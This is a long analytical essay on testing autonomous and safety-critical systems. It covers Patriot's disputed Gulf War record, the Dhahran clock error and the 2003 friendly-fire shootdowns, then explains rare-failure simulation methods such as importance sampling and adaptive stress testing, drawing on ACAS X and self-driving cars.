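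These tests provide much less evidence about intercontinental missiles. In June 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the first milestone test had been a complete success and that an autonomous system had defeated every threat. NDTV Profit's *What Is Golden Dome?* (2026) reported that the threats he described were drones and cruise missiles. He referred to "a multitude" of them, which is too vague for an outsider to calculate even the simplest bound on the failure rate.

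Gibson promised "bigger and more complex" tests over the following year, but in late August their funding still depended on Congress. The Missile Defense Agency is moving its own programme towards more frequent tests, which DOT&E planned to review during fiscal 2026. In its implementation plan for Golden Dome, the Pentagon reportedly expects only a demonstration under ideal conditions by the end of 2028, according to NDTV Profit.

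## Patriot in 1991 and 2003

No country has fired intercontinental missiles at the United States, so nobody can compare the predictions for GMD with a real attack. Such a comparison is possible for Patriot, the US Army's mobile air-defence system, because its crews used it in two wars against Iraq. A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and eight launchers. Its computer tracks and classifies targets. The crew can decide whether to launch, or the computer can launch missiles automatically, and in that mode Patriot is an autonomous weapon.

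Raytheon designed Patriot to shoot down Soviet aircraft, and the Army had it modified in the 1980s to stop short-range ballistic missiles too. Hildreth (1992) noted in *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness*, written for Congress, that according to the Army, the new version had succeeded in every peacetime engineering test against a missile target.

### Missiles that broke up

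Most of the missiles that Iraq fired in 1991 were Al-Husseins, a modified version of the Soviet Scud B. Iraqi engineers had doubled the range to about 600 km by lengthening the fuel tanks and cutting the warhead from 1,000 kg to about 300 kg. The modified missile typically broke up on re-entry. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) gives several possible reasons. The missile re-entered faster than a normal Scud, so the air pushed harder on it. The longer body and lighter nose also moved its centre of gravity backwards, which made it less stable, and it may have been flying partly sideways.

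The warhead then fell, sometimes in a spiral, ahead of a stream of debris, and the battery had to tell it apart from the debris. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War* (1992), crews fired at least 45% of their 158 Patriots at debris or false targets. Theodore Postol (1992), a physicist at MIT, told Congress about one engagement in which a Patriot appeared to home on a piece of fuel tank, probably in part because the warhead was harder for radar to detect. The warhead exploded on the ground about 11 seconds later.

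During the war, Israeli experts studied the intercept attempts with staff from Raytheon and the US Army. They found that Patriot couldn't distinguish the warhead from debris, and that its fuse was ineffective at such high closing speeds. Neither problem had appeared in Patriot's perfect test record, so the test targets presumably hadn't behaved like Al-Husseins.

A better threat model might have helped. The instability follows from ordinary aerodynamics, and Hildreth suggested that the Iran–Iraq war and Iraq's own missile tests could supply data on how these missiles performed. An engineer who simulated the longer body and lighter warhead could probably have predicted that the missile might break up, though not the radar echo of every piece. A more detailed simulation of the standard Scud B would not have helped, because Iraq was firing a modified version.

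### Scoring the engagements

On 18 January 1991 General Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander, wrongly announced that a Patriot had destroyed a Scud over Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. Defense One (2023) reports that congressional investigators found no satellite evidence of a launch, and the Army then confirmed that radar interference from nearby jets had created a false target.

The Army's claims fell steadily after the war.

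| Date of claim | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| During the war | 100% |
| March 1991 | 96% |
| May 1991 | 69% |
| April 1992 | 59% |

The final figure combines a 40% success rate against Scuds over Israel with a 70% rate over Saudi Arabia, and it includes hits that may not have destroyed the warhead. The Army had high confidence that Patriot had destroyed the warhead for only 25% of the Scuds it engaged, or about 11 of 44.

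GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) reduced even that number. GAO found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only four engagements, about 9% of the total. Such evidence included a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments or fragment holes in it, and radar data showing a Scud slowing sharply amid new debris. For the other seven, the evidence showed at best that a Patriot had come close. Slate's *How good are those Patriot missiles?* (2003) later reported the 9% as the share of Scuds that Patriot destroyed, but GAO had concluded that the data couldn't establish that share.

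The data were poor partly because Patriot had no built-in recorder. American commanders had portable recorders but decided not to use them because they feared the devices might shut the system down. Crews could print out tracking data by pressing a button, but they seldom did so during an attack.

The computer's "probable kill" signal meant only that the Patriot had exploded near where the computer expected the target to be. The computer would record a probable kill even if the fuse went off at up to six times the distance needed for a likely kill.

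The Army also treated the absence of reported damage on the ground as evidence that Patriot had destroyed the warhead, although some Scuds landed in the desert or the sea and others were duds. In Saudi Arabia, the Army relied on a survey by one engineer, who covered about a third of the engagements and often reached a crater after someone had filled it in. Another main source was a spreadsheet of telephone reports, in which some operators claimed to have destroyed more warheads than Iraq had launched missiles.

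Hildreth further noted that where the evidence was thin, the Army's assessment relied on an assumption from the pre-war tests that Patriot could be expected to destroy Scuds. Combat results scored this way can't be used to check those tests. Hildreth also objected that the scoring system had no category for "unknown". In its revised study the Army scored two engagements as unknown, although the evidence was weak for many more.

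At the 1992 hearing, the Army replied that it had done its best to collect data in a war rather than on a test range. It said it knew Patriot had succeeded operationally, but that it had no scientific proof. Wartime conditions are a fair excuse for the gaps in the data, but they don't justify precise success rates.

If observers had known how each of the 44 engagements ended, the sample would have been useful. With 22 clear successes, for example, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would have run from about 35% to 65%. Disagreement over how to score the engagements produced a much wider range of estimates.

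### The argument over the videotapes

Postol and his MIT colleague George Lewis tried to score the engagements from television news footage. A Patriot's pellets are likely to destroy a warhead only within about 5 to 10 metres. A typical video camera records 30 frames a second, and a Scud travelling at 2 km per second moves about 70 metres between frames. Peter Zimmerman, a physicist who testified alongside Postol, argued that video would therefore mislead viewers, because the Scud has moved on by the first frame that shows the explosion, so even a perfect intercept looks late.

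Postol and Lewis's method, as Sullivan and colleagues explain it, allows for this. Let *d* be the distance the Scud appears to move between frames. In the first frame that shows the fireball, suppose the Scud is *N* of these distances away from its centre. The Patriot exploded at most one frame earlier, so the Scud can have moved by at most one *d* since then, and

true miss distance ≥ *d* × (*N* − 1)

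An oblique camera angle makes distances look shorter, so the measured miss distance is still a lower bound. Postol and Lewis counted a clear miss only when *N* was at least 3, which means a miss of at least 140 metres for a Scud moving at 2 km per second and filmed from the side. If the fireball covered the Scud, they counted a possible kill. None of the attempts they measured fell between these two groups, so the exact cutoff did not affect the counts.

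Postol told Congress that all but two to four of roughly 25 intercept attempts had missed by hundreds of metres. He and Lewis eventually scored 27 to 29 of the 44 engagements, although the footage for 12 of these didn't show the Scud and the fireball together.

Charles Zraket, a former president of the research organisation MITRE, considered ground damage a better guide. He argued that a Scud warhead could demolish almost any house, so the lack of widespread devastation in Israel and eastern Saudi Arabia meant something had stopped the warheads. The argument is reasonable for a warhead known to have come down in a city, but some Scuds that nobody had fired at were also duds or burned only partially. Postol had compared the damage in Israel before and after the Patriots arrived and found more afterwards. The difference was not statistically significant, but it was hard to reconcile with the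 Army's claim of 96%.

Sullivan's group, which began as a panel of the American Physical Society, found the technical objections to the video analysis "largely wanting" and the analysis's results in "absolute contradiction" with the Army's. The group had no access to the Army's classified scores for individual engagements. Moshe Arens, Israel's defence minister during the war, said Patriot had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel. Together, the video analysis and the Israeli accounts make the Army's 59% very hard to believe, though they don't establish the true rate.

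### The clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991 a Scud hit a barracks in Dhahran and killed 28 American soldiers. Alpha Battery, which was defending the air base there, never fired at the missile. According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the battery's computer was searching the wrong part of the sky for it.

When Patriot's radar detects a possible Scud, the computer predicts where the object will appear next. It then processes only the echoes from the range gate, a window around that point. An object inside the window counts as a confirmed Scud.

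The prediction depends on the target's speed and the time of the last detection. Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, which the computer had to convert into seconds. One-tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one-third has no exact decimal form, and the computer could store only 24 bits. The conversion therefore lost about a ten-millionth of a second for every tenth counted. The loss grew for as long as the computer ran, and the window moved with it:

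shift ≈ target speed × 0.00000095 × seconds of running time

GAO's figures imply a target speed of about 2 km per second.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error | Shift of the window |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0034 s | 7 m |
| 8 | 0.0275 s | 55 m |
| 20 | 0.0687 s | 137 m |
| 48 | 0.1648 s | 330 m |
| 72 | 0.2472 s | 494 m |
| 100 | 0.3433 s | 687 m |

Patriot couldn't track a Scud once the window had shifted by half, which took about 20 hours of running. Alpha Battery had been running for more than 100 hours, so its window had shifted about five times that far.

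The error had mattered little in the role Patriot was designed for. In Europe, a battery was meant to run for only a few hours in one place and shoot at aircraft flying at up to Mach 2. After four hours, the window for such an aircraft would have shifted by about 9 metres.

The Army learned of the problem two weeks before the attack. Israeli crews did use data recorders, and on 11 February their data showed the window had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The shift was proportional to running time, so a simple calculation would have given the 20-hour limit, but Army officials didn't do it. They assumed other crews never ran their batteries that long. They released corrected software on 16 February and five days later warned crews about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Switching the system off and on, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock.

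GAO says the new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991) cited Army documents that put its arrival in Saudi Arabia on 24 February. Both accounts could be true if the software took two days to reach the battery after arriving in the country.

A single run of the actual Patriot code, lasting about 20 hours and ending with a simulated Scud, would have revealed this fault. A more realistic simulated missile would not have revealed it. A simulation of the software's specification, like the Navy's MEDUSA, would also have missed it, because its clock would presumably have kept the correct time. The Army had a software test facility in Huntsville, Alabama, where GAO's staff later intercepted simulated Scuds. But if testers had restarted the clock before each ten-minute engagement, the window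 would never have shifted by much more than a metre, even over a million runs. The Army ran an endurance test after the war.

### Two friendly aircraft

In 2003 Patriot did much better against missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported that crews engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success. The Army claimed a perfect record. Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information disputed this in *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003) because the Army's own report listed 23 Iraqi launches. The counts of nine and 23 don't necessarily conflict, since Patriot crews were not meant to stop missiles heading outside the areas they defended.

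Even nine successes in nine engagements leave an upper bound of 28% on the failure rate. If the probable success was really a failure, the bound rises to 43%. The Iraqi missiles were also relatively slow and did not break up, so they did not test whether Patriot could now distinguish a warhead from debris.

Patriot crews also shot down two friendly aircraft. On 22 March a Patriot destroyed a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for this class covered many types of missile from around the world and were so broad that a jet coming in to land could meet them.

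Patriot's equipment for identifying friend or foe (IFF) sent the Tornado a coded radio query and received no reply. The inquiry concluded that the aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not display. The Patriot battery might also have recognised the aircraft by a second, unencrypted set of codes, but nobody had loaded them. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.

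The crew had about a minute to decide. Their instructors had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had spent little time on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the crew had followed the rules. The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including those rules.

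Testers could have exposed the classification error cheaply in simulation by feeding the computer the flight paths of aircraft returning to Kuwaiti bases, with the IFF switched off. This condition was plausible because the encrypted IFF had already performed poorly in many exercises. The Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. A simulation would be less likely to reproduce the battery's lack of codes and communications equipment, since its designers would normally assume a fully equipped battery.

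On 2 April Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes how one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and reported it to the command centre, which also labelled it a missile. Seconds later, another battery made the same mistake. Each report made the operators more confident in the other reports, and the command centre ordered two launches.

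If a fault in the batteries' common software caused both errors, the second report added almost no evidence to the first, just as extra GMD interceptors add little when they all share a fault. A simulation of a single battery can't show operators reinforcing each other's mistakes. The published summary did not explain why either battery misidentified the jet, so it is unclear whether a larger simulation would have reproduced the original error.

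### A crowded sky

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the 2003 campaign, while Patriot crews engaged nine missiles. The Defense Science Board described Patriot's operating procedure as largely automatic, a design suited to heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to airspace full of friendly aircraft.

The mix of targets affects how far a crew should trust an alarm. Suppose Patriot detects every enemy missile and mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile on one sortie in 10,000. In a war with nine missiles and 41,000 sorties, it would produce nine true alarms and about four false ones. With 900 missiles and the same number of sorties, fewer than one alarm in 200 would be false. The computer would be equally accurate in both wars, but in the first, a crew that fired at every alarm would aim a far larger share of its shots at friendly aircraft.

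The two mistaken shootdowns amount to about one in 20,000 sorties. To show in advance that the rate was lower than that, testers would have needed about 60,000 friendly sorties with no shootdowns. Only a simulator could have run that many, and its result would have depended on how often the simulated IFF failed. If it never failed, the simulator would probably have produced far too few mistaken shootdowns.

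The Board recommended giving operators more control over Patriot and creating safe return corridors for aircraft. More human control would presumably reduce mistaken shootdowns, but it might also let more missiles through in a heavy attack, so testers would have to check any new procedure under conditions like those of both 1991 and 2003.

The danger extends beyond Patriot. In December 2024 an American warship shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that was misidentified as an anti-ship missile, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*.

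### Combat data for later models

Supporters of simulation can reply that these failures supply the data earlier models lacked. Sullivan and colleagues wrote that the 1991 engagements were more realistic than anything a test range could create, and far more numerous. Israeli recordings revealed the clock error, and the Army modified Patriot's software six times during the conflict. Testers can now simulate missiles that break up, batteries that run for days and friendly aircraft with failed IFF. In 2017, DOT&E reported that Patriot's operational test included separate phases for sustained operations, a flight simulator and interoperability.

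This is a good argument for recording every engagement, but combat data are most useful when they show a specific fault. Eight hours of Israeli recordings were enough to reveal the drifting clock, regardless of whether the Scuds were destroyed. Validating a model's predicted success rate also requires knowing how the engagements ended. A model of the 1991 Patriot that predicted success in 60% of engagements would match the Army's final score almost exactly, but it would overestimate the success rate more than sixfold if only the four engagements with strong evidence were real successes.

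Combat data also cover only one enemy at one time, even if that enemy does not deliberately adapt. A model validated against the nine missiles of 2003 would be untested on missile break-up, and one validated against the Scuds of 1991 would be largely untested on recognising friendly jets.

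## Aircraft collision avoidance and the search for rare failures

Checking how often Patriot would shoot down friendly aircraft would have taken about 60,000 simulated sorties, and rarer failures require far more runs. The Navy's torpedo simulator runs in real time, so it would take about 1,900 years to simulate 100 million ten-minute engagements.

Two methods find rare failures with fewer simulation runs. Importance sampling makes failures more common in the simulation, then corrects the estimated failure rate to account for this. Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. Testers could use both on autonomous weapons. Civil aviation offers a well-documented case for judging these methods in ACAS X, an automatic system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them how to avoid it.

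ACAS X is the successor to TCAS, the collision avoidance system that large airliners must carry in the United States and many other countries. According to *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System* (2022), TCAS uses rules of thumb that are difficult to adapt to drones and newer tracking equipment. Engineers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory wanted to derive the rules by computer instead. They model how aircraft are likely to move, and the computer works out which instruction has the best expected result in each situation. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) describes this approach in a report to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In September 2018 RTCA, a body that sets standards for aviation equipment, accepted ACAS X as the replacement for TCAS.

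Typically 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision, the airliner version tells the pilot to climb, descend or level off, and the pilot carries out the instruction. Another version, ACAS Xu, is for large uncrewed aircraft.

### Encounters built from radar records

Nobody can test such a system by sending thousands of real aircraft towards each other. Lincoln Laboratory therefore used a large body of radar data covering all US airspace to build an encounter model, a statistical model of how aircraft fly when they come close to one another. The model draws a starting position, speed and heading for each aircraft, then its pilot's turns, climbs and descents. It also gives the probability of each draw, which both methods need.

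The main measure of safety is the near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the results for three sets of simulated encounters.

| Encounter set | Encounters | Near collisions per 10,000, TCAS | Near collisions per 10,000, ACAS X |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
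| Lincoln Laboratory's radar-based model | 6.0 million | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| SAVAL | 75.2 million | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 411 | 187 |

ACAS X did better in all three sets of encounters, and in a separate comparison it issued about half as many alerts. But its rate of near collisions was over 100 times higher in the third set than in the first. The 75 million encounters in the second set produced about 27,000 near collisions, which puts the statistical uncertainty at about 0.6% if every run counted equally. The choice of encounters therefore affected the estimated rate far more than further runs could.

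Radar records make aircraft collision avoidance a good case for simulation. Radar tracks aircraft every day, and their pilots follow published procedures, want to avoid a collision, and change their habits slowly. Weapon testers have no such record of an enemy, whose behaviour may not follow any stable distribution.

Even so, the encounter model's estimates are least certain for the manoeuvres that matter most, because real pilots rarely make them. Lee and colleagues believe that sudden, violent climbs towards another aircraft are even rarer than the model predicts. One reason is that ACAS X alerts pilots to nearby traffic before it gives an instruction, and the simulator left out the effect of those alerts.

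### Making failures common and correcting for it

Plain sampling draws simulation runs from the ordinary mix of conditions. The relative error of the estimated failure rate (its standard error divided by the rate) is then about one over the square root of the number of failures observed. A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures, or about 100 million runs if the simulated weapon fails once in a million engagements.

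Importance sampling draws the runs from an altered mix in which failures are common. Let *g*(*x*) be the probability density of conditions *x* in the ordinary mix and *h*(*x*) their density in the altered one. Each run gets the weight *g*(*x*)/*h*(*x*), so a run counts for less if the alteration made its conditions more likely. The estimate from *n* runs is

failure rate ≈ (1/*n*) × Σ *f*ᵢ × *g*(*x*ᵢ)/*h*(*x*ᵢ)

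where *f*ᵢ is 1 if run *i* fails and 0 if it doesn't.

In the simplest case, one run in ten fails under the altered mix and all the failures have the same weight. That weight must be 0.00001, because a tenth of it must equal the failure probability of one in a million. The relative error is √(0.9/(0.1 × *n*)), which falls to 10% after 900 runs. On the torpedo simulator, 900 ten-minute runs would take about six days.

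Weights usually vary from run to run. For example, a hypothetical weapon might fail whenever a gust from the right exceeds 4.75 standard deviations, which happens about once in a million engagements if gusts follow a normal distribution. Testers could centre the distribution on 4.75 instead, and about half of the runs would then fail. A gust at exactly 4.75 would have a weight of about 0.000013, and one at 5.75 would have a weight about 115 times smaller. Despite this variation, about 540 runs would reduce the relative error to 10%.

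The method gets harder to use as the number of disturbances grows, because the weight of a run is the product of the weights for each disturbance. If the testers also shift 40 other disturbances by half a standard deviation each, none of which affects whether the weapon fails, the shifts only make the weights vary more, and the number of runs needed rises from 540 to about 14 million.

### When the sampler misses a region

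If the weapon also fails when a gust from the left exceeds 4.75 standard deviations, the true failure rate is two in a million. Because the testers have centred their gusts on the right, any one run has about a one in 10²¹ chance of containing such a gust. They will therefore still report a failure rate of one in a million, with a relative error of 10%.

The error could be much larger. If the weapon were weaker on its left side and failed there at 4.26 standard deviations, the true rate would be about eleven times the estimate. The reported error would still be 10%, because testers calculate it only from the failures they have found.

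The estimate is still unbiased, but it comes out too low in any test of practical size. If a gust of 4.75 standard deviations from the left occurred in the altered mix, its weight would be about 500 trillion, and such runs would raise the average to the correct value only over an astronomical number of repetitions.

Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, prove a general version of this result for two failure regions on opposite sides of a normal distribution. When the sampler covers only one region, the estimate settles near that region's probability, and the usual error check does not reveal the problem. They also showed the effect in a two-dimensional test problem whose true answer they could calculate. A sampler that had found only one region gave estimates about 50% too low, usually with a stated error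 below 5%.

Drawing a tenth of the runs from the ordinary mix partly solves the problem, because it caps every weight at ten and so keeps a single surprising failure from ruining the estimate. But testers would still need about ten million runs, on average, to see one gust from the left.

They can also compare a shortcut with plain sampling on a problem where both are feasible. Thipphavong's *Accelerated Monte Carlo Simulation for Safety Analysis of the Advanced Airspace Concept* did this for a proposed air traffic control system. The shortcut combined simulation with a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures lead to an accident. It ran more than ten times faster than plain sampling, and its risk estimates agreed to within about 10%. This is reassuring, but a problem with rarer failures could still have a failure region that the easier problem lacks.

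### Choosing the altered mix

The best altered mix would contain only failures, in the same proportions as in the ordinary mix. Every run would then have the same weight, equal to the failure rate, so a single run would give the exact answer. Testers can't construct this mix because they would already need to know the failure rate they are trying to find.

The cross-entropy method is a way to find a usable approximation to the ideal mix. Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn, in *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*, describe it as adaptive importance sampling. Testers first choose a family of distributions, such as bell curves with an adjustable centre. They then look for the member closest to the ideal mix, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.

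The search proceeds in rounds because the first runs contain no failures to learn from. Testers run perhaps a thousand simulations from the ordinary mix, keep the 10% that came closest to failing, and fit a new distribution to those. They draw the next thousand from it and repeat the process, weighting the runs they keep to correct for the changed distribution. They stop when the worst 10% are all real failures. For the weapon that fails only in gusts from the right, the centre of the distribution would move from 0 to about 1.8, 3.3, 4.8 and 4.9 standard deviations. Testers would therefore find a good altered mix in four rounds for a failure that occurs once in a million runs under plain sampling.

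The result depends heavily on the chosen family. A bell curve of fixed width can't cover strong gusts from both sides, and once one round happens to favour the right, later rounds will contain few gusts from the left. In Arief and colleagues' two-dimensional problem, the cross-entropy method with a single bell curve gave the estimate that was 50% too low. A mixture of two bell curves performed well, but someone had to know that two were enough. In a five-dimensional problem where failures lay in every direction, mixtures of up to 75 bell curves still gave estimates that were too low.

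### Certificates against missed regions

Arief and colleagues propose a method with a mathematical guarantee. It calculates an upper bound on the failure rate rather than estimating the rate itself. The guarantee requires failures to be monotone, meaning that if one combination of disturbances causes a failure, any combination at least as extreme in every respect does too.

Under this assumption, each successful run rules out failure in all milder conditions. If the weapon succeeds in a gust of 3 standard deviations with sensor noise of 2, it will also succeed in a gust of 2 with noise of 1. After some preliminary runs, testers treat every combination that no success has ruled out as a failure. The resulting region may be too large, but it includes every real failure.

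Its boundary is also jagged, which slows the optimisation that follows. Arief and colleagues therefore train a neural network to draw a simpler boundary, then move it until it encloses the whole region. An optimisation program finds every point where failure is locally most likely, and the final runs sample around all of them. In the two-dimensional problem, the simpler boundary reduced the number of these points from 64 to two.

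They tried the method on a simulated self-driving car that follows another car for a minute while the driver in front changes speed at random every four seconds. The method needed about 1,000 runs and 400 seconds to check whether the crash rate was below one in 100 million. They estimated that plain sampling would take 3.7 months. In a simpler test with a random walk, the upper bounds were at most two and a half times the true probability.

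Failures are plausibly monotone when a car follows another that brakes harder and harder. To support the assumption, Arief and colleagues plotted crashes against pairs of variables drawn from five of the fifteen in the simulation. Recognition software is much less likely to fail monotonically. It may mistake a fishing boat for a patrol boat at an angle of 40 degrees but identify it correctly at 30 and 50. The success at 50 degrees would then wrongly rule out the failure at 40, and the certified upper bound could be too low. Arief and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't apply when failures aren't monotone.

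### Searching for the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing treats the search for a failure as a series of decisions. At each time step an algorithm picks a disturbance, such as a turn by one of the aircraft. The simulator moves forward one step, and the algorithm receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts it learns which disturbances earn the highest total, which is

total reward = log *g*(*x*₁) + log *g*(*x*₂) + … + log *g*(*x*ₜ) + final reward

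Each *g*(*x*) is the probability density of the chosen disturbance at that step. The final reward is a fixed bonus if the run ends in failure. Otherwise it is minus the miss distance, which helps guide the algorithm towards a failure.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so if the bonus for failure is large enough, the path with the highest total is the most likely one that ends in failure. Suppose a collision could result from either one violent manoeuvre with a probability of one in a million or six ordinary turns in a row, each with a probability of one in five. The six turns together have a probability of about one in 16,000, so they would receive the higher total. Without the logarithms in the reward, the algorithm would tend to report absurd failures, such as a pilot who deliberately flies into another aircraft.

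The FAA supplied ACAS X to Lee's team as compiled software whose internal state they couldn't read or reset. Their algorithm therefore chose seeds, the numbers that start the simulator's random-number generator. The same series of seeds always reproduces the same encounter, so the algorithm could return to any moment by replaying the series from the start.

To choose among seeds, Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, a method also common in game-playing programs. It stores the series already tried as a branching tree. At each branch it picks the seed with the highest value of

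estimated reward + *c* × √(log *N* / *n*)

where *N* is the number of visits to that branch and *n* the number of times it has tried that seed. The second term favours seeds with few tries, and the constant *c* sets how strongly. When the algorithm reaches a new branch, it completes the encounter with random seeds and uses the result to update its estimates.

### What the search found in ACAS X

Lee and colleagues first tested one prototype in encounters with two and three aircraft. They then ran a later prototype and TCAS side by side to find encounters in which only one of them failed.

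| Search | Starting encounters | Simulations for each | Encounters with a near collision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two aircraft with ACAS X | 100 | 2,000 | 18 |
| Three aircraft with ACAS X | 100 | 1,000 | 25 |
| ACAS X fails and TCAS doesn't | 2,700 | 3,000 | 10 |
| TCAS fails and ACAS X doesn't | 2,700 | 3,000 | 22 |

In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, run on a laptop, plain sampling had the same computing time as the tree search but found no near collisions.

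The failures usually had several causes. In one encounter, two aircraft turned towards each other and crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the first pilot responded to an instruction. That pilot then began to climb from below the other aircraft, and the reversal of the instruction came too late. Some failures happened because ACAS X waited longer than TCAS before giving an instruction. The delay avoids unnecessary alerts, but it leaves less time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast.

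The most useful result came from encounters with three aircraft. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, instructing one to climb and the other to descend. In rare cases all three received conflicting messages and ended up with the same instruction, so they closed in without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of the problem and were working on it, which suggests the search finds real design faults without knowledge of how the software works.

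These numbers are not failure rates. The search found a near collision in 18% of the two-aircraft encounters because it tried 2,000 versions of each and steered them towards failure. Plain sampling from the same encounter model gave a rate of about 0.017% for a later version of ACAS X, roughly a thousand times lower. A faster computer or a better search algorithm would raise the 18% without changing the safety of ACAS X.

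The algorithm also gives a probability density for each path, which was 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ in the example of the two turning aircraft. The density is useful for ranking similar paths, but it isn't the probability of the encounter, and it would change if distances were measured in metres instead of feet. Adding up the densities of the paths found wouldn't give the chance of a near collision.

An unsuccessful search also doesn't show that a system is safe. The algorithm found no near collision in the other 82 two-aircraft encounters, and Lee and colleagues say they can't tell whether none was possible or the algorithm missed it. For the same reason, the comparison between 22 and 10 encounters is only weak evidence that ACAS X is safer than TCAS. The millions of plain runs are much better evidence. Lee and colleagues say their searches contributed to the case for certifying ACAS X, where the two kinds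 of evidence could complement each other.

The simulator also limited what the search could find. Its sensors had no noise, and its pilots always obeyed instructions, responding five seconds after the first and three seconds after any later one. The algorithm could change only how the pilots flew when they weren't following an instruction, so it could not find a collision caused by a faulty altitude reading or a pilot who ignored a warning. In the tests with three aircraft, the starting positions came from a simple geometric pattern instead of radar records.

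The search could help testers of autonomous weapons choose live trials. When it finds a plausible failure, they can recreate the conditions on the range. If the weapon fails in the same way, one live shot has confirmed a real fault. If it succeeds, the testers have a reason to examine the simulator. The side-by-side search would suit weapons with frequent software updates, because it looks for conditions in which the new software fails and the old software doesn't.

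### Faster tests for self-driving cars

Self-driving cars pose the same problem on a larger scale. Arief and colleagues use 1.5 accidents per 100 million miles as the benchmark for human drivers. Estimating a rate that low to within 10% by plain sampling would take nearly seven billion miles.

In March 2023 University of Michigan researchers claimed in *Nature* that their method sped up such tests by 1,000 to 100,000 times. If the claim holds for this benchmark, seven billion miles would shrink to between about 70,000 and seven million. The method, dense reinforcement learning, trains the vehicles around the car under test to create dangerous situations. According to Mcity, the university's test centre for self-driving cars, the researchers removed long, uneventful stretches of driving from the training data and kept moments such as another driver running a red light. A neural network trained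 only on these moments learns when a nearby vehicle's manoeuvre is likely to test the car.

Mcity's simulations use data from real traffic, much as ACAS X uses radar data. The traffic data come from sensors at intersections in Ann Arbor and Detroit, according to CCAT, a federally funded transport research centre that helped pay for the study. The sensors record the type, speed and movement of each road user. But two cities are a much narrower sample than all US airspace, and road users elsewhere may behave differently.

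The researchers also drove a real car on a test track among virtual vehicles. This removes errors in simulating the car's steering and brakes. But the car's cameras and radar can't detect virtual vehicles directly, so the test mainly covers its decisions and driving. Shuo Feng, one of the researchers, said in a press release that the method would also help validate medical robots and aerospace systems (Michigan Engineering, 2023). That may be true where good records of normal behaviour exist. In any application, analysts can calculate an accident rate from the tests only if they weight each run for how much they altered the traffic or other normal conditions.

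Research since then has concentrated on difficulties that importance sampling already had. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) lists them as the rarity of failures, the number of variables and the variety of ways a car can fail. It uses a diffusion model, the type of neural network used in many image generators, to generate failures of a simulated car as it crosses an intersection where there is another vehicle. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) develops altered mixes that combine several distributions, for use in problems with many variables.

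*Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) criticises rare-event methods because they often rely on simplified traffic models, which can produce unrealistic scenarios. Its own method searches over the complete paths of all vehicles and penalises departures from normal traffic. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites dense reinforcement learning as evidence that trained algorithms can expose failures, but doesn't treat the method as a substitute for a realistic simulator.

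### Failures that exist only in the real system

Importance sampling and adaptive stress testing save computing time, but neither reduces simulator error or changes the 13.9% upper bound from the twenty live shots in the worked example.

Parashar, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations*, found that even a thorough search of a simulator can predict real failures poorly. They tested a robot arm that pushed a T-shaped block to a target and a small racing car that followed a set line. For each, they searched a simplified simulation for failures and used the results to predict when the real machine would fail. The predictions were 11% accurate for the arm and 36% accurate for the car. One likely reason for the arm's low figure is that the simulation modelled the block and the tip of the arm but not the motion of the arm itself.

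Adding a limited number of trials on the real machines raised the accuracy to 89% and 100%. Parashar and colleagues chose these trials from conditions that the simulation had rated as safe, since the simulation could not predict failures there. They spread the first trials across those conditions and trained a statistical model on the results. They then repeatedly tested conditions that the updated model still rated as safe and that were far from those already tested.

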